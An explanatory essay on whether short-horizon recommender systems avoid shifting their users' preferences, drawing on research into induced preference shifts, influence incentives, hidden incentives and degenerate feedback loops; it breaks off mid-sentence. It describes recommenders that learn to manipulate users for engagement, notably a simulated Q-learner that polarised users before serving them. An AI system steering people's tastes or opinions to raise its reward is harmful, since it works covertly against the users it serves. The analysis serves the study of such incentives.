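# Do myopic recommender systems avoid manipulating their users' preferences?

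## What is a myopic recommender, and what counts as manipulating preferences?

A recommender system is software that picks a few items for each user from a catalogue too large to browse. YouTube uses one to line up videos, Netflix to suggest films and Spotify to build playlists. For most such systems, engineers train a model on what people clicked, watched or bought, and the model ranks items for the next visit. But what people watch and read also affects their tastes, so a system that serves someone's preferences can change them.

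The worry is that a system that maximises clicks or watch time over months could do better once its users' tastes have moved towards whatever is easiest to supply. One proposed remedy is to keep the system *myopic*, so that it picks each recommendation only for the immediate response. Whether this works depends a good deal on what it is meant to prevent, and researchers use the word "manipulation" for several different things.

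### The recommendation loop

At each step the system shows the user a slate, a short list of items. She picks one or ignores them all. The system records her engagement (a click, minutes watched, a rating) and uses the record to choose the next slate. The item may also have changed her slightly, leaving her better informed, bored with the topic, or keener on it. Language models now do part of this work, including profiling users and making decisions. Park, Lee and Lee (2026) point out in *Echoes in the Loop* that researchers have barely explored how the models' biases and hallucinations spread through this feedback loop.

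The notation here comes from *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022). The slate at step t is sₜ, and the item the user chooses from it is xₜ. Her preferences are a vector uₜ, with one number for each feature of the content. Each item is a vector of the same length, and its value to her is the inner product uₜ · xₜ, found by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results.

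Suppose news stories have just two features, dry reporting and sensation. A reader with preferences (0.8, 0.2) values a purely dry story, (1, 0), at 0.8 and a purely sensational one, (0, 1), at 0.2. Her preferences are part of an internal state zₜ, which also includes anything else that drives her later behaviour, such as her beliefs about what the site will show her tomorrow. A *policy* is the rule for choosing the next slate based on the history of slates and choices.

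It is hard to model how the state changes, and simulations have to assume a rule for it. In *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019), Ie, Jain and colleagues, mostly from Google and YouTube, gave each simulated user an interest between −1 and 1 in each of 20 topics. Consuming an item nudges the user's interest in its topic, and the stronger the existing interest, the more likely the nudge is to be upwards. At an interest of 0.6, the chance of an upward nudge is 80 per cent. Entrenched interests move less than neutral ones. The model is stylised, as the team says, but it captures how consumption feeds back into taste, which is the feature that matters here.

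### Horizon and discount factor

Write rₜ for the reward at step t, that is, the engagement the system records. A system that plans ahead maximises a *return*, the sum of present and future rewards with later ones counting for less:

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a click ten steps away counts for about a third as much as a click now. At γ = 0, only the first term, rₜ, remains, and the recommender is called myopic. Some researchers instead cut the sum off after a fixed number of steps, called the *horizon*. A horizon of one step is equivalent to γ = 0.

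The news reader example shows how the discount factor affects the system's choice. Suppose, unrealistically, that a single sensational story would permanently change her preferences from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.3, 0.9), and that she reads whatever the site shows her. Showing only dry stories earns 0.8 at every step. Showing only sensational stories earns 0.2 at the first step and 0.9 at every later step. With γ = 0, the returns are 0.8 for dry stories and 0.2 for sensational ones, so the system shows her dry stories. With γ = 0.9, the returns are 8.0 and 8.3, so the system earns more by changing her preferences. This is true for any γ above about 0.86.

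Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems to act over many steps, puts the same point in a more general form. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, spell out how a recommender fits it: the state is the user and her history, the action is the items on offer, the reward is her feedback, and the transition is the recommendation's effect on the state. The value of showing slate s to a user in state z is then

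Q(z, s) = R(z, s) + γ Σ P(z′ | z, s) V(z′)

Here R is the expected immediate engagement, P(z′ | z, s) is the probability that the slate moves the reader into state z′, V(z′) is the system's expected return from her once she is in that state, and the sum runs over all the states she might end up in. Setting γ to zero removes the second term, including P, from the objective. Most of the difficulty with using myopia as a safeguard arises because the reader still changes according to P.

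Click prediction is at the myopic end of the scale. The model estimates the probability that the user will click on each candidate item, and the site shows the items with the highest scores. A contextual bandit also optimizes only the immediate reward, but it sometimes shows items whose reward is uncertain, because it learns only from what it has shown. It assumes that the current recommendation does not affect the next visit. Reinforcement learning covers the rest of the scale, but it can also be myopic. Ie and colleagues note that with a discount factor of γ = 0, it produces a model equivalent to a myopic one. They also reported that most practical recommenders of the time estimated only immediate engagement. By 2023, several large platforms seemed to be considering a move to long-term metrics.

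A "step" has no natural length, though, so a system that maximises watch time over one evening's session is short-sighted compared with one that plans over a year, but far-sighted compared with one that optimises a single slate. A model with γ = 0 may also be part of an outer loop in which engineers tune and select models by their later results.

### Shifts, baselines and incentives

A *preference shift* is a change in uₜ, which represents how the user values items. Changes in what the site shows her or what she clicks often accompany a preference shift but are distinct from it. Ordinary engagement metrics don't account for preference shifts in either direction. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues observe that a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still count as performing well, provided she stayed engaged.

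A reader's preferences can also shift for reasons other than the recommender. The *induced shift* is the difference between where her preferences end up and a *baseline*, where they would have ended up otherwise. Suppose her weight on sensation rises from 0.2 to 0.6 in an election year, and would have reached 0.5 without any recommender. The shift is 0.4, but the induced shift is only 0.1. If the baseline is instead a chronological feed full of lurid headlines, which would have raised her weight to 0.7, the induced shift is −0.1, so the recommender left her with less taste for sensation than that feed would have.

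So the choice of baseline can reverse the answer, and no choice is neutral. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) suggest that "the absence of a recommender" could mean random recommendations, a reverse-chronological feed, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all.

An *influence incentive* is a property of the objective. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, define the natural evolution of a person's evaluations as how they would change under a policy that does nothing. A policy influences the person if it produces a different evolution. An objective creates an incentive for influence if *every* policy that is optimal for it influences her. If even one optimal policy doesn't, there is no such incentive, because the system can do as well as possible without influencing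 her.

This definition is broad enough to include cases where the system gains nothing from changing the user's preferences. Suppose that on a slow news day the best dry story is dull, a lurid one is sure to get the click, and reading the lurid one slightly alters the reader's taste. Every policy that maximises the chance of a click tonight shows the lurid story, so under this definition the system has an influence incentive even at a horizon of one. But the reader's taste changes only after the click, so the change does nothing to help the system get it.

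An older definition gives a different result. It uses causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of what affects what. As Carroll, Chan and colleagues explain, under this definition a system has an incentive to control something only if a path runs from the system's action, through that thing, to its reward. In the slow-news case, no such path runs through the reader's later taste. Because the two definitions give different results for myopic recommenders, it is worth asking separately whether the shift in taste itself increases the system's reward.

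### Four criteria for manipulation

Carroll, Chan and colleagues find that existing notions of manipulation vary along four axes, and discuss how one might measure each. They do not offer a single definition.

One axis is *incentive*, meaning whether influencing the person increases the reward the system receives in training. An incentive is not enough for manipulation, since a system may never learn to act on it if it has too little data or training. An incentive is also not strictly necessary, because a system with random settings could in principle behave manipulatively by accident.

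*Intent* is meant to separate accidents from systematic behaviour. They say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, and they make no claim about machine minds. One proposal they discuss treats an action as intended, roughly, when the system had alternatives and the action was at least as good as any of them, judged by the system's own model of the world and its own goals. This is difficult to check when that model is implicit in the system's weights. A plain click predictor with no representation of how readers change seems to have little that could count as such an intent.

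*Covertness* is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. It distinguishes manipulation from persuasion, where she knows about the influence and meaningfully assents to it, and from coercion, where she knows but does not assent. Few people understand how their feeds work, so many recommenders may already meet this criterion.

That leaves *harm*. Carroll, Chan and colleagues take up a definition on which an action harms someone if that person would have been better off on balance without it. This definition raises the baseline problem again, along with a dispute over what "better off" means.

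When a myopic news site's reader drifts towards sensational stories, the site's influence is probably covert and may be harmful. But the site probably has no incentive, in the narrow causal sense, to change the reader's preferences, and probably doesn't intend to. Anyone who defines manipulation as requiring intent can therefore conclude that the site isn't manipulative without checking whether the reader is worse off.

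*Understanding or Manipulation* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) uses a much simpler test, equating manipulation with "any significant change in preference". Carroll, Chan and colleagues reject this because people change without anyone manipulating them and many changes are good, as when a news recommender keeps someone's beliefs up to date. They also resist the stricter-sounding view that all intentional influence is manipulative. For example, software that orders mathematics exercises so that pupils learn faster is meant to influence them, and a person can ask a recommender to get her interested in mathematics. Similarly, in the simulation by Ie and colleagues, long-horizon systems could gain by nudging users towards topics with better material, which gave them an incentive to shift preferences in a way many users might welcome.

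The simple test also misses cases. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023), a study of Amazon's book recommendations, starts from a similarly loose idea, that changing preferences "could plausibly count as manipulation", but it aims to measure whether the recommender has made it *harder* for users to change. If the system keeps a reader in a genre she would have outgrown, her preferences show no change from their starting point, but the induced shift is large when measured against a baseline in which she moves on.

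### Three claims that are easy to run together

Someone who argues that a myopic recommender is safe for its users' preferences could be claiming that the system gains nothing from shifting preferences, that it does not shift them, or that the shifts it causes do no harm. The news reader example can show how these claims differ.

Suppose a news site recommends whichever story is most likely to get the next click, and on slow days that is a lurid one. Each lurid story a reader clicks on makes the next a little more appealing to her, and after a year she has lost her taste for dry reporting. Her preferences shifted even though the system's objective never included later clicks.

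A site with a long horizon may stand to gain from a shift in a reader's preferences even when no shift occurs. Suppose the site would profit if a reader came to love scandal, but she has read the same two columnists for thirty years and nothing on the front page changes her tastes.

Suppose instead that she does drift, and the livelier stories get her following local politics, which she had always ignored and is glad to have found. That is an induced shift, but it is hard to call it harmful. The same drift might leave a friend anxious and misinformed.

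If a recommender induces no preference shift relative to a sensible baseline, it induces no harmful shift. No other inference among the three claims is safe. A short horizon most directly supports the claim that the system gains nothing from shifting preferences, but that claim does not establish either of the other two.

### Why clicks cannot settle it

If the reader used to click on dry stories and now clicks on sensational ones, her taste seems to have changed.

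A change in a reader's clicks does not necessarily mean that her preferences have changed, because clicks also depend on the slate of stories she is shown. In a standard model of choice, the conditional logit, the chance of picking an item is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. Suppose a reader values dry stories at 0.8 and sensational ones at 0.2, and always clicks on something. From a slate with two dry stories and one sensational one, she picks the sensational story about 22 per cent of the time. With these values unchanged, she picks a sensational story about 52 per cent of the time from a slate with one dry story and two sensational ones.

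An analyst who knows the slates can correct for this, but only by assuming a choice model. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues assume one to infer preferences from choices, and they test the method on simulated users because nobody can check the results against a real user's true preferences. Users also react to the system itself. *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?* (2021) reports interviews showing that people understand recommenders well enough to predict how they behave, and hypothesises that this changes the feedback people give. A reader might skip a gossip item she would enjoy to keep her feed from filling up with gossip.

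Even a perfect record of her preferences would lack the baseline, because it would cover only the year she actually had. Rising engagement doesn't help much either, because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, it can mean that the system understands its users better or that it exploits their lapses in rationality. Click logs also don't record the system's objective and training, which we would need to know to tell whether it gains from a shift. Nor are the logs enough to identify harm, since a reader who is delighted with her new taste for scandal can leave the same log as one who wishes she could stop.

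## Why would a short horizon be expected to prevent manipulation?

The case for myopia starts from the worry that a recommender without it might change its users' preferences. The best-known version comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, in *Human Compatible* (2019). zdgroff (2021) quotes the passage in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* Designers typically build social media algorithms to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items in front of her. Russell thinks an algorithm can do this better by changing her preferences to make her more predictable than by looking for items she already likes to click on. It can then show her items that she is likely to click on.

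A site can get more clicks from a reader whose preferences are more predictable. Suppose a reader wants either politics or sport each day, with equal probability, and the site has room for one story. Whichever it picks, she clicks on half the days. If she comes to want politics nine days out of ten, the site can show politics every day and get a click on 90 per cent of them, even though she is no keener on news than before. Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe Russell's worry slightly differently, as users becoming easier to satisfy. For example, a reader who will click on anything about a celebrity is easy to satisfy and also gives the site more clicks.

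A story can change a reader's preferences only after she has decided whether to click on it, so any extra clicks that result go to later stories.

zdgroff calls Russell's claim bold and asks for evidence. That is a fair request, because the argument is about what would pay. For it to describe a real system, recommendations must be able to move tastes, moving them must earn more than it costs, and the training process must find this out. The models that follow take it for granted that tastes can move, and they are most useful on the other two points.

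### A reward function that can change

Reinforcement learning's usual framework of states, actions, transitions and rewards, known as a Markov decision process (MDP), has a single fixed reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues replace the fixed reward function with one that can change. Their *Dynamic Reward MDP* is

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of states of the outside world and A is the set of actions. Each θ in Θ is a "cognitive state" of the user, which includes her preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how she evaluates what the system does. The transition function T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) gives the joint probability of the next world state and the next cognitive state, so an action can change both. R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) is the reward for a step as the user would judge it in cognitive state θ.

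In an ordinary MDP, each step has one score. Here the same step can have several, because a reader who loves scandal and the reader she used to be may disagree about the same front page. Someone therefore has to decide whose score counts. Engineers who train a long-horizon recommender on clicks make that decision without noticing it. The clicks arrive as they happen, from the user as she is at that moment, so the system in effect maximises what Carroll, Foote and colleagues call *real-time reward*:

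U_RT = R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … over H steps

Judging each moment by the preferences the user has at that time has some appeal, since the user is the one living through it. But the system's earlier actions help determine what those preferences will be.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The main example in their paper involves a man called Bob and a system that can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them puts Bob in an "influenced" state at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his "natural" state. The rewards depend on which Bob is judging:

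| Bob's current state | The system does nothing | The system shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Bob starts in his natural state. If the system does nothing at every step, it gets a reward of 10 each time. If it shows him conspiracy theories at every step, it gets a reward of −100 for the first step, because Bob still evaluates that step by his natural preferences, and 100 for each later step.

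| Horizon | Total for doing nothing | Total for influencing Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 4 steps | 40 | 200 |

Over H steps the totals are 10H and 100H − 200, so influence pays from the third step on. Mixing the two actions does no better at any of these horizons. With a discount factor in place of a cut-off, influence pays for any γ above 0.55. (One appendix table lists this example among kinds of influence that are optimal at every horizon. That conflicts with the payoffs and with the paper's main text, which also puts the threshold at three.)

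In an example from Carroll, Foote and colleagues, Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she rates nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. The arithmetic is the same as in Bob's case, yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone. A one-step horizon prevents both the welcome and the unwelcome influence, because nothing in the objective distinguishes them.

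If the numbers are right, Bob loses 100 once and gains 100 a step from then on, so someone could object that perhaps the system should convert him. Carroll, Foote and colleagues reply that adding up the scores assumes natural Bob and influenced Bob use the same scale, which philosophers and economists dispute. Letting natural Bob score the conversion lower when the horizon is longer doesn't help, because influenced Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and this could go on forever.

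A second example is harder to dismiss because the user would rather be left alone both before and after the system influences her. Her original self rates being left alone at 5 and influence at 0, while her influenced self rates them at 25 and 20. Over two steps, leaving her alone earns 5 + 5 = 10, but influencing her and then stopping earns 0 + 25 = 25, so maximising real-time reward favours influencing her. With a one-step horizon, the system leaves her alone, because that earns 5 and influencing her earns 0.

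### When a long enough horizon makes influence pay

Bob's numbers are made up, but Carroll, Foote and colleagues prove that the pattern holds for a class of cases. In these cases, the user has only two possible reward functions, an original one, θ_old, and a changed one, θ_new. The numbers of states and actions are finite, and nothing happens by chance. The user changes from θ_old to θ_new only when the system takes a particular action in a particular state that it is able to reach, and the change is permanent.

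Write r̄(π, s, θ) for the average reward per step that policy π earns in the very long run, starting from state s with a user in cognitive state θ:

r̄(π, s, θ) = lim (1/h) U_RT over the first h steps, as h → ∞

Let s₀ be the starting state and s′ the state just after the influencing action. Their Theorem 1 is that if some policy π satisfies

r̄(π, s′, θ_new) − max r̄(π_old, s₀, θ_old) > ε

for some positive ε, then at any sufficiently long horizon every policy that maximises real-time reward influences the user. The maximum runs over all the policies π_old that never change her. In words, if the changed user is worth more per step than the system could ever get from the original one, a system that plans far enough ahead will change her.

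In the proof, the system takes a fixed number of steps to reach the right state and take the influencing action, and loses a fixed amount of reward, C, in doing so. After that, it gains more than ε per step on average, so once the horizon is well past C/ε, the total gain exceeds the loss and keeps growing.

Bob's case does not quite meet the conditions, because he goes back to normal whenever the system stops. If his conversion were permanent, his case would meet them easily, because the influenced Bob is worth 100 a step and the natural Bob is worth 10.

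The argument depends heavily on the condition that the change is irreversible and the changed user stays more valuable. In another example in the paper's appendix, the benefit wears off. Doing nothing earns a reward of 1 at each step. Influencing the user earns −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually turning negative. Over five steps, influence earns a total of 4 and doing nothing earns 5. Over six steps, influence leads by 10 to 6. It stays ahead until the horizon reaches 16 steps, when it trails by 15 to 16, and it remains behind at all longer horizons. A longer horizon can therefore also remove an incentive to influence someone, and Carroll, Foote and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every such incentive. Clickbait, for example, can increase reward at a horizon of one.

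Still, they identify two ways a shorter horizon helps. If a kind of influence takes ten steps, a system trained in five-step episodes can't complete it during training and so can't learn that it works. And where influence reduces reward at first, as it does with Bob, a short horizon may end before the system has made up the loss.

### A learner that found the strategy

Theorem 1 is about which policies are best, but a learning algorithm may never find the best policy. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, built a small simulation to test whether a standard algorithm would find it. They use *user tampering* to mean that a recommender manipulates a user's opinions as part of a policy to maximise her long-term engagement.

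Their simulated site recommends 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. Each user is represented by three probabilities of clicking, one for each type of source. The "strong left" user starts at 0.4 for left-wing articles and 0.1 for each of the others. The "moderate left" user starts at 0.3 for left-wing, 0.25 for centrist and 0.1 for right-wing articles. Two right-wing users mirror these, and a centrist user starts at 0.4 for centrist articles and 0.2 for each of the others. The site receives a reward of 1 for each click, with a discount factor of 0.999, so a click on the last article counts for about 97 per cent of a click on the first.

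The site can change its users only by showing them articles from the other side. Each time it shows a left-wing user a right-wing article, her probability of clicking on *left-wing* articles is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1. The same happens in reverse to right-wing users. No click probability can rise above 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research suggesting that heavy exposure to the other side's content can make people on social media more polarised, though they say their version greatly simplifies the effect.

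The recommender learned its policy with the basic version of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, because this version provably converges towards the policy with the highest reward. The neural-network version that industry uses might have settled on a harmless policy only because it failed to find one with a higher reward.

They then ran 10,000 test sessions with each user. With left-wing users, the recommender spent most of the first quarter of the session on left-wing and centrist articles, which let it identify the type of user. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked on. In the second half it mainly showed left-wing articles to users who had by then become more left-wing. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With the centrist, whom the polarisation rule doesn't affect, its recommendations stayed close to her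 initial tastes. The same phases appeared with four users who weren't in the recommender's training.

A rough calculation shows why showing the strong-left user right-wing articles first gets more clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans report only that the polarising factor averages more than 1, so the calculation uses a constant 1.1. It also relies on the site already knowing that it has this user. Thirty left-wing articles get 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. Seven right-wing articles get only 0.7 clicks, but they raise her chance of clicking a left-wing article to the maximum of 0.75. The remaining 23 left-wing articles then get 17.25 clicks, for a total of almost 18.

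The simulation shows that an ordinary algorithm can find and use a polarising effect without being instructed to look for it and without an explicit model of anyone's opinions. It is not evidence that real users react this way, because the polarisation was built into the simulation.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared their recommender with a simple baseline that chose the first ten articles at random and then stuck with whichever source had the best record so far. The baseline earned similar rewards. They see this as further cause for concern, because their recommender kept learning to tamper through several rounds of retraining when it could have done about as well without tampering. The result could also mean that tampering gained the site rather little. Neither interpretation is quite safe, because ten random articles include about three from the opposing side, so the baseline accidentally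 polarised its users a bit too.

### What changes at a horizon of one

Q-learning keeps an estimate of Q(z, s), the value of showing slate s to a user in state z. After each step it moves the estimate a little way towards

r + γ max Q(z′, s′)

Here r is the reward just received, z′ is the user's current state, and the maximum is over the slates s′ that the site could show her next. The second term gives early recommendations credit for later clicks. When polarised users start to click on left-wing articles three times out of four, the estimates for showing them those articles go up. This raises the estimate for the recommendation one step earlier, then the one before that, and eventually the one for the right-wing article that began the process.

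With γ = 0, the estimate moves towards r alone. For the strong-left user at the start of a session, a left-wing article is worth 0.4 and a right-wing one 0.1. Nothing she does later can raise the 0.1, however long training continues. A myopic learner with accurate information about its user therefore has no incentive to begin the detour. This is the central argument for myopia. Its appeal is that nobody has to specify which changes in users are bad, or even know which are possible.

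Causal influence diagrams give a more general form of the argument, which doesn't depend on the learning algorithm. Kasirzadeh and Evans include the user's hidden opinions in their diagram, because her click history does not fully describe her. They imagine two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one because she follows politics and the other because his friends were in the cover photos. The system has identical records for them, but the first student is more likely to click on a story about federal politics.

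Two of the routes from a recommendation to a reward matter here:

recommendation now → click now → reward now

recommendation now → opinion next → click next → reward next

The upper route is the one the designers want, where the system earns its reward by showing people things they already like. The lower route goes through the user's opinions. Because that route also ends in a reward, the system has an *instrumental control incentive* on those opinions, a term Kasirzadeh and Evans use following earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues. The system has an actual goal of changing opinions only if it can also change them in a way that increases its expected reward.

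At a horizon of one, only "reward now" belongs to the objective. The lower route still leads from the recommendation to the user's next opinion and on to her next click, but it no longer ends in a reward that counts. Her opinions do affect the present click, but those are the opinions she had before the present recommendation. So no path runs from the action through opinion to the reward, and the incentive is absent. (A path-specific objective is a more selective alternative, which keeps the later rewards and removes only the influence that reaches them through opinion.)

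The argument assumes that the user's opinions don't change between the recommendation and the reward, and whether that holds depends on how one draws the graph. If one step is a whole evening and the reward is the evening's total watch time, the first video can change her opinions so that she watches more of the fifth, all within a single step. Shortening the horizon also doesn't remove the arrow from the recommendation to her next opinion.

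This last point is a problem for one of Kasirzadeh and Evans's definitions. They count a system as *exploiting* user tampering if, in some state, its recommendation differs from the one the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations never affected later opinions. The definition fits their Q-learner well, but a myopic recommender could also meet it. After a run of right-wing articles, it might pick a left-wing article where it would otherwise have picked a centrist one, only because the user had become more left-wing in the meantime. It would be responding to a change it had caused, but it wouldn't have caused the change in order to benefit from it.

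### Hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for cases where a learning system's outputs change the data it later receives. A recommender can cause such a shift by changing which people use the site or what those people like. These shifts need not be bad. If a device that warns drivers of collisions works, its later data will contain fewer collisions.

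In their terms, an incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually performs the behaviour.

If a recommender's owners judge it by how accurately it predicts clicks over a year, there is an incentive to drive away readers who are harder to predict, because losing them would improve its accuracy. This incentive is hidden from a myopic recommender that gets no feedback on how its choices affect who comes back. An outer loop can reveal the incentive if it runs several versions of the recommender side by side, checks their results every month and copies the most accurate, because the monthly results reflect who came back. Even then, the recommender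 might not pursue the incentive, because it may be too hard to work out which stories drive people away, or because changing the tastes of those who stay may improve accuracy more.

If a recommender shows no sign of steering its users in a test, the incentive to steer may be absent, hidden, or exposed to a learner that has had too little data to act on it. The test can't distinguish these cases. If the incentive is exposed, more data could lead the recommender to start steering, and if it is hidden, a new outer loop could have the same effect, even if engineers leave the reward unchanged. Krueger and colleagues stress that making learners myopic is harder than it sounds. In their experiments, some learners with γ = 0 still found the long-term strategy.

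Krueger and colleagues are not entirely consistent about whether myopia removes an incentive or hides it. In one place they state that myopic learners have no incentive to cause shifts, because a shift can only improve future performance. Elsewhere they describe the incentive in myopic reinforcement learning as present, and undesirable to pursue. Both statements can be true, because a shift brings no gain in the one-step reward that the learner maximises but may greatly improve the system's performance over a year. "Hidden" is the safer word, since people who run recommenders usually care about performance over the year.

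Krueger and colleagues note in a footnote that having no incentive to change people's preferences is different from having an incentive to *preserve* them. They think having no incentive is often better, since people should be free to change their minds when they meet a good argument or new evidence. A system rewarded for keeping its users' preferences the same would have an incentive to keep good arguments away from them. They also point out that a behaviour may still occur incidentally after the incentive for it is removed.

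At a horizon of one step, the best policy leaves natural Bob alone. But if he has already become a conspiracy theorist, perhaps because of a friend, the best one-step policy shows him conspiracy theories at every step, because it is scored by his current preferences and he now rates them at 100. It does nothing to bring back his old views. Suppose instead that a system scores every step by Bob's initial preferences, and that he was a conspiracy theorist at the start. If he later drifts out of it by himself, the best policy is to pull him back in. A myopic system has no reason to undo his recovery, because its objective doesn't include what Bob will want later. This rules out long-term plans to change or preserve his preferences, but it doesn't protect him from side effects.

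### Does Russell's argument describe real recommenders?

Russell's passage is about systems that maximise click-through, but a sceptic could object that his mechanism doesn't apply to a plain click predictor. Such a predictor scores each item only by the chance of a click on that item, so an item gets no higher score today for making the user more predictable next month. Russell's mechanism works only if the system gets credit for those later clicks.

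Many real systems seem to fit this description. According to *Ranking by engagement* (2023), social media platforms rank content mainly by the predicted probability of engagement, choosing for each user the items that she is likely to click on, reply to or retweet. If so, a sceptic can argue that these systems don't manipulate people, because they select items based on predicted responses and not as part of a strategy to change anyone. Their choices may still change people's tastes, as television schedules and supermarket shelves do.

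The sceptic can also point out that it is unclear whether the changes happened. In *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) describe the evidence for the first three ideas in their title as mixed, and complain that almost every research paper seems to define them differently. Mixed evidence is a reason not to treat Russell's story as an established account of what social media has done, though it doesn't prove that recommenders leave people's tastes unchanged.

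The sceptic seems right that most recommenders are already myopic, at least in their ranking models. If so, shortening the horizon as a remedy would change little, and myopia does not prevent whatever shifts in users' tastes these systems now cause.

According to *Ranking by engagement*, platforms use engagement-ranked feeds to retain users. In platforms' experiments, users with these feeds consistently spend more time on the platform than users with chronological feeds, and are substantially more likely to still be using it in the long run. The ranking model may optimize only for the next click, but the people who decide whether to keep it look at results from months later. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the company can have an incentive to change users that stays hidden from the model.

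## How can a recommender shift tastes without gaining from the shift?

A click predictor with a one-step horizon has no incentive to change users' tastes, but it can still change them. If people come to like what they often see, a system that keeps showing a user her current favourite will strengthen her preference for it, even if she only slightly preferred it at first. A toy model with one user, two topics and illustrative numbers shows how large this effect can become.

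### A user with two topics

Suppose a user likes topic A with strength p and topic B with strength 1 − p. At each step the site shows her one item, and her taste moves a fraction h of the way towards that item's topic. After an item on A, p rises by h(1 − p). After an item on B, it falls by hp. If the site shows A with probability f(p), the expected change is

h(f(p) − p)

Her taste for A therefore grows, on average, whenever A takes up a larger share of her feed than of her taste.

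Let p start at 0.55 and h be 0.1. A *greedy* system always shows the topic she currently likes more, so it shows A every time. Each showing removes a tenth of the remaining gap between p and 1.

| How the site chooses | Expected p after 10 steps | Expected p after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Always the current favourite | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| A with probability p | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| At random | 0.52 | 0.51 |

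After 20 steps, the greedy system has turned a near-tie into a very strong preference. Two users who start at 0.51 and 0.49 have almost the same taste, but the system moves one towards A and the other towards B. Users with strong preferences change less, since someone who starts at 0.9 can move only 0.1 further.

The site does get more engagement as a result. If the reward for an item is how much she likes its topic, the reward rises from 0.55 to 0.95 over the 20 steps. But the system never chose A to get that increase. At the first step it compared 0.55 with 0.45, and it would have made the same choice even if her tastes could never change.

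The drift can occur even when the site isn't strictly greedy. If the site shows A with probability p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), A gets about 60 per cent of the feed when p is 0.55, and her taste still moves towards A on average.

Showing A with probability p is neutral on average. For any one user, though, a chance run of A items raises p, which makes further A items more likely. With h = 0.1, nearly every user ends up close to one of the two extremes within a few hundred steps, 55 per cent of them at A. The average taste in a large group would still be about 0.55.

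*The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (2023) reports a more extreme case, using a different model of users and recommendations. In that model, the system strongly affects individual users' opinions, but the distribution of opinions across the population stays the same. Stable results across repeated surveys are therefore weak evidence that a recommender has not changed people's opinions.

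### When the other topic pays better

Now suppose B earns the site 1.2 times as much as A for the same amount of liking, perhaps because its advertisers pay more. At p = 0.55, an item on A earns 0.55 and an item on B earns 1.2 × 0.45 = 0.54. The greedy system still picks A, and as her taste for A grows, its reward per step approaches 1.

A system that plans ahead shows her B from the start. It earns 0.01 less than the greedy system at the first step, but at the second it earns 0.606 while the greedy system earns 0.595, so it is already ahead in total. Its reward per step approaches 1.2 as she loses nearly all interest in A. If the site discounts later rewards, always showing B still earns more than always showing A for any discount factor above one third.

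Both systems change her tastes almost as much as possible, the greedy one by about 0.45 towards A and the planner by about 0.55 towards B. But only the planner chooses its topic because her tastes can change. If they were fixed, the greedy system would still show A, while the planner would switch from B to A, since B would never become worth more.

In this example, a short horizon removes the system's incentive to convert her to B, but her tastes still shift almost as much. Someone worried about advertisers paying to change her tastes should prefer the greedy system, but there is little reason to prefer either system if the goal is for her to keep both interests.

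### Interest that grows without limit

The two-topic model assumes one particular rule for how taste changes. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) looked for more general conditions under which a user's interests move arbitrarily far from where they started. In their model, a user's interest in each item can be any positive or negative number. Her interests are *weakly degenerate* if their distance from the starting point eventually exceeds any given limit, even if it later falls back below that limit. They are *strongly degenerate* if the distance eventually stays above any given limit.

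To separate the user's part from the recommender's, the DeepMind team first imagined a site that shows a single item forever. Leaving aside a technical continuity condition, the user's interest in the item is weakly degenerate if there is some threshold above which it always has a chance of rising and below which it always has a chance of falling. Strong degeneracy also requires that each change in interest is limited in size and that, once interest is far enough from zero in either direction, the average change moves it further from zero by at least some fixed amount.

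A simple rule meets all these conditions. Suppose a click raises interest slightly, ignoring the item lowers it slightly, and people click more on what interests them. A fan then clicks nearly every time and becomes more of a fan, while someone who dislikes the item ignores it and comes to dislike it more. The rule doesn't include the recommender's objective. Under this rule, the user's reactions determine whether her tastes drift, and the recommender affects how quickly by choosing what to show her and how often.

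Jiang and colleagues then simulated a site with 100 items that showed five at a time for 5,000 steps. They compared five ways of choosing:

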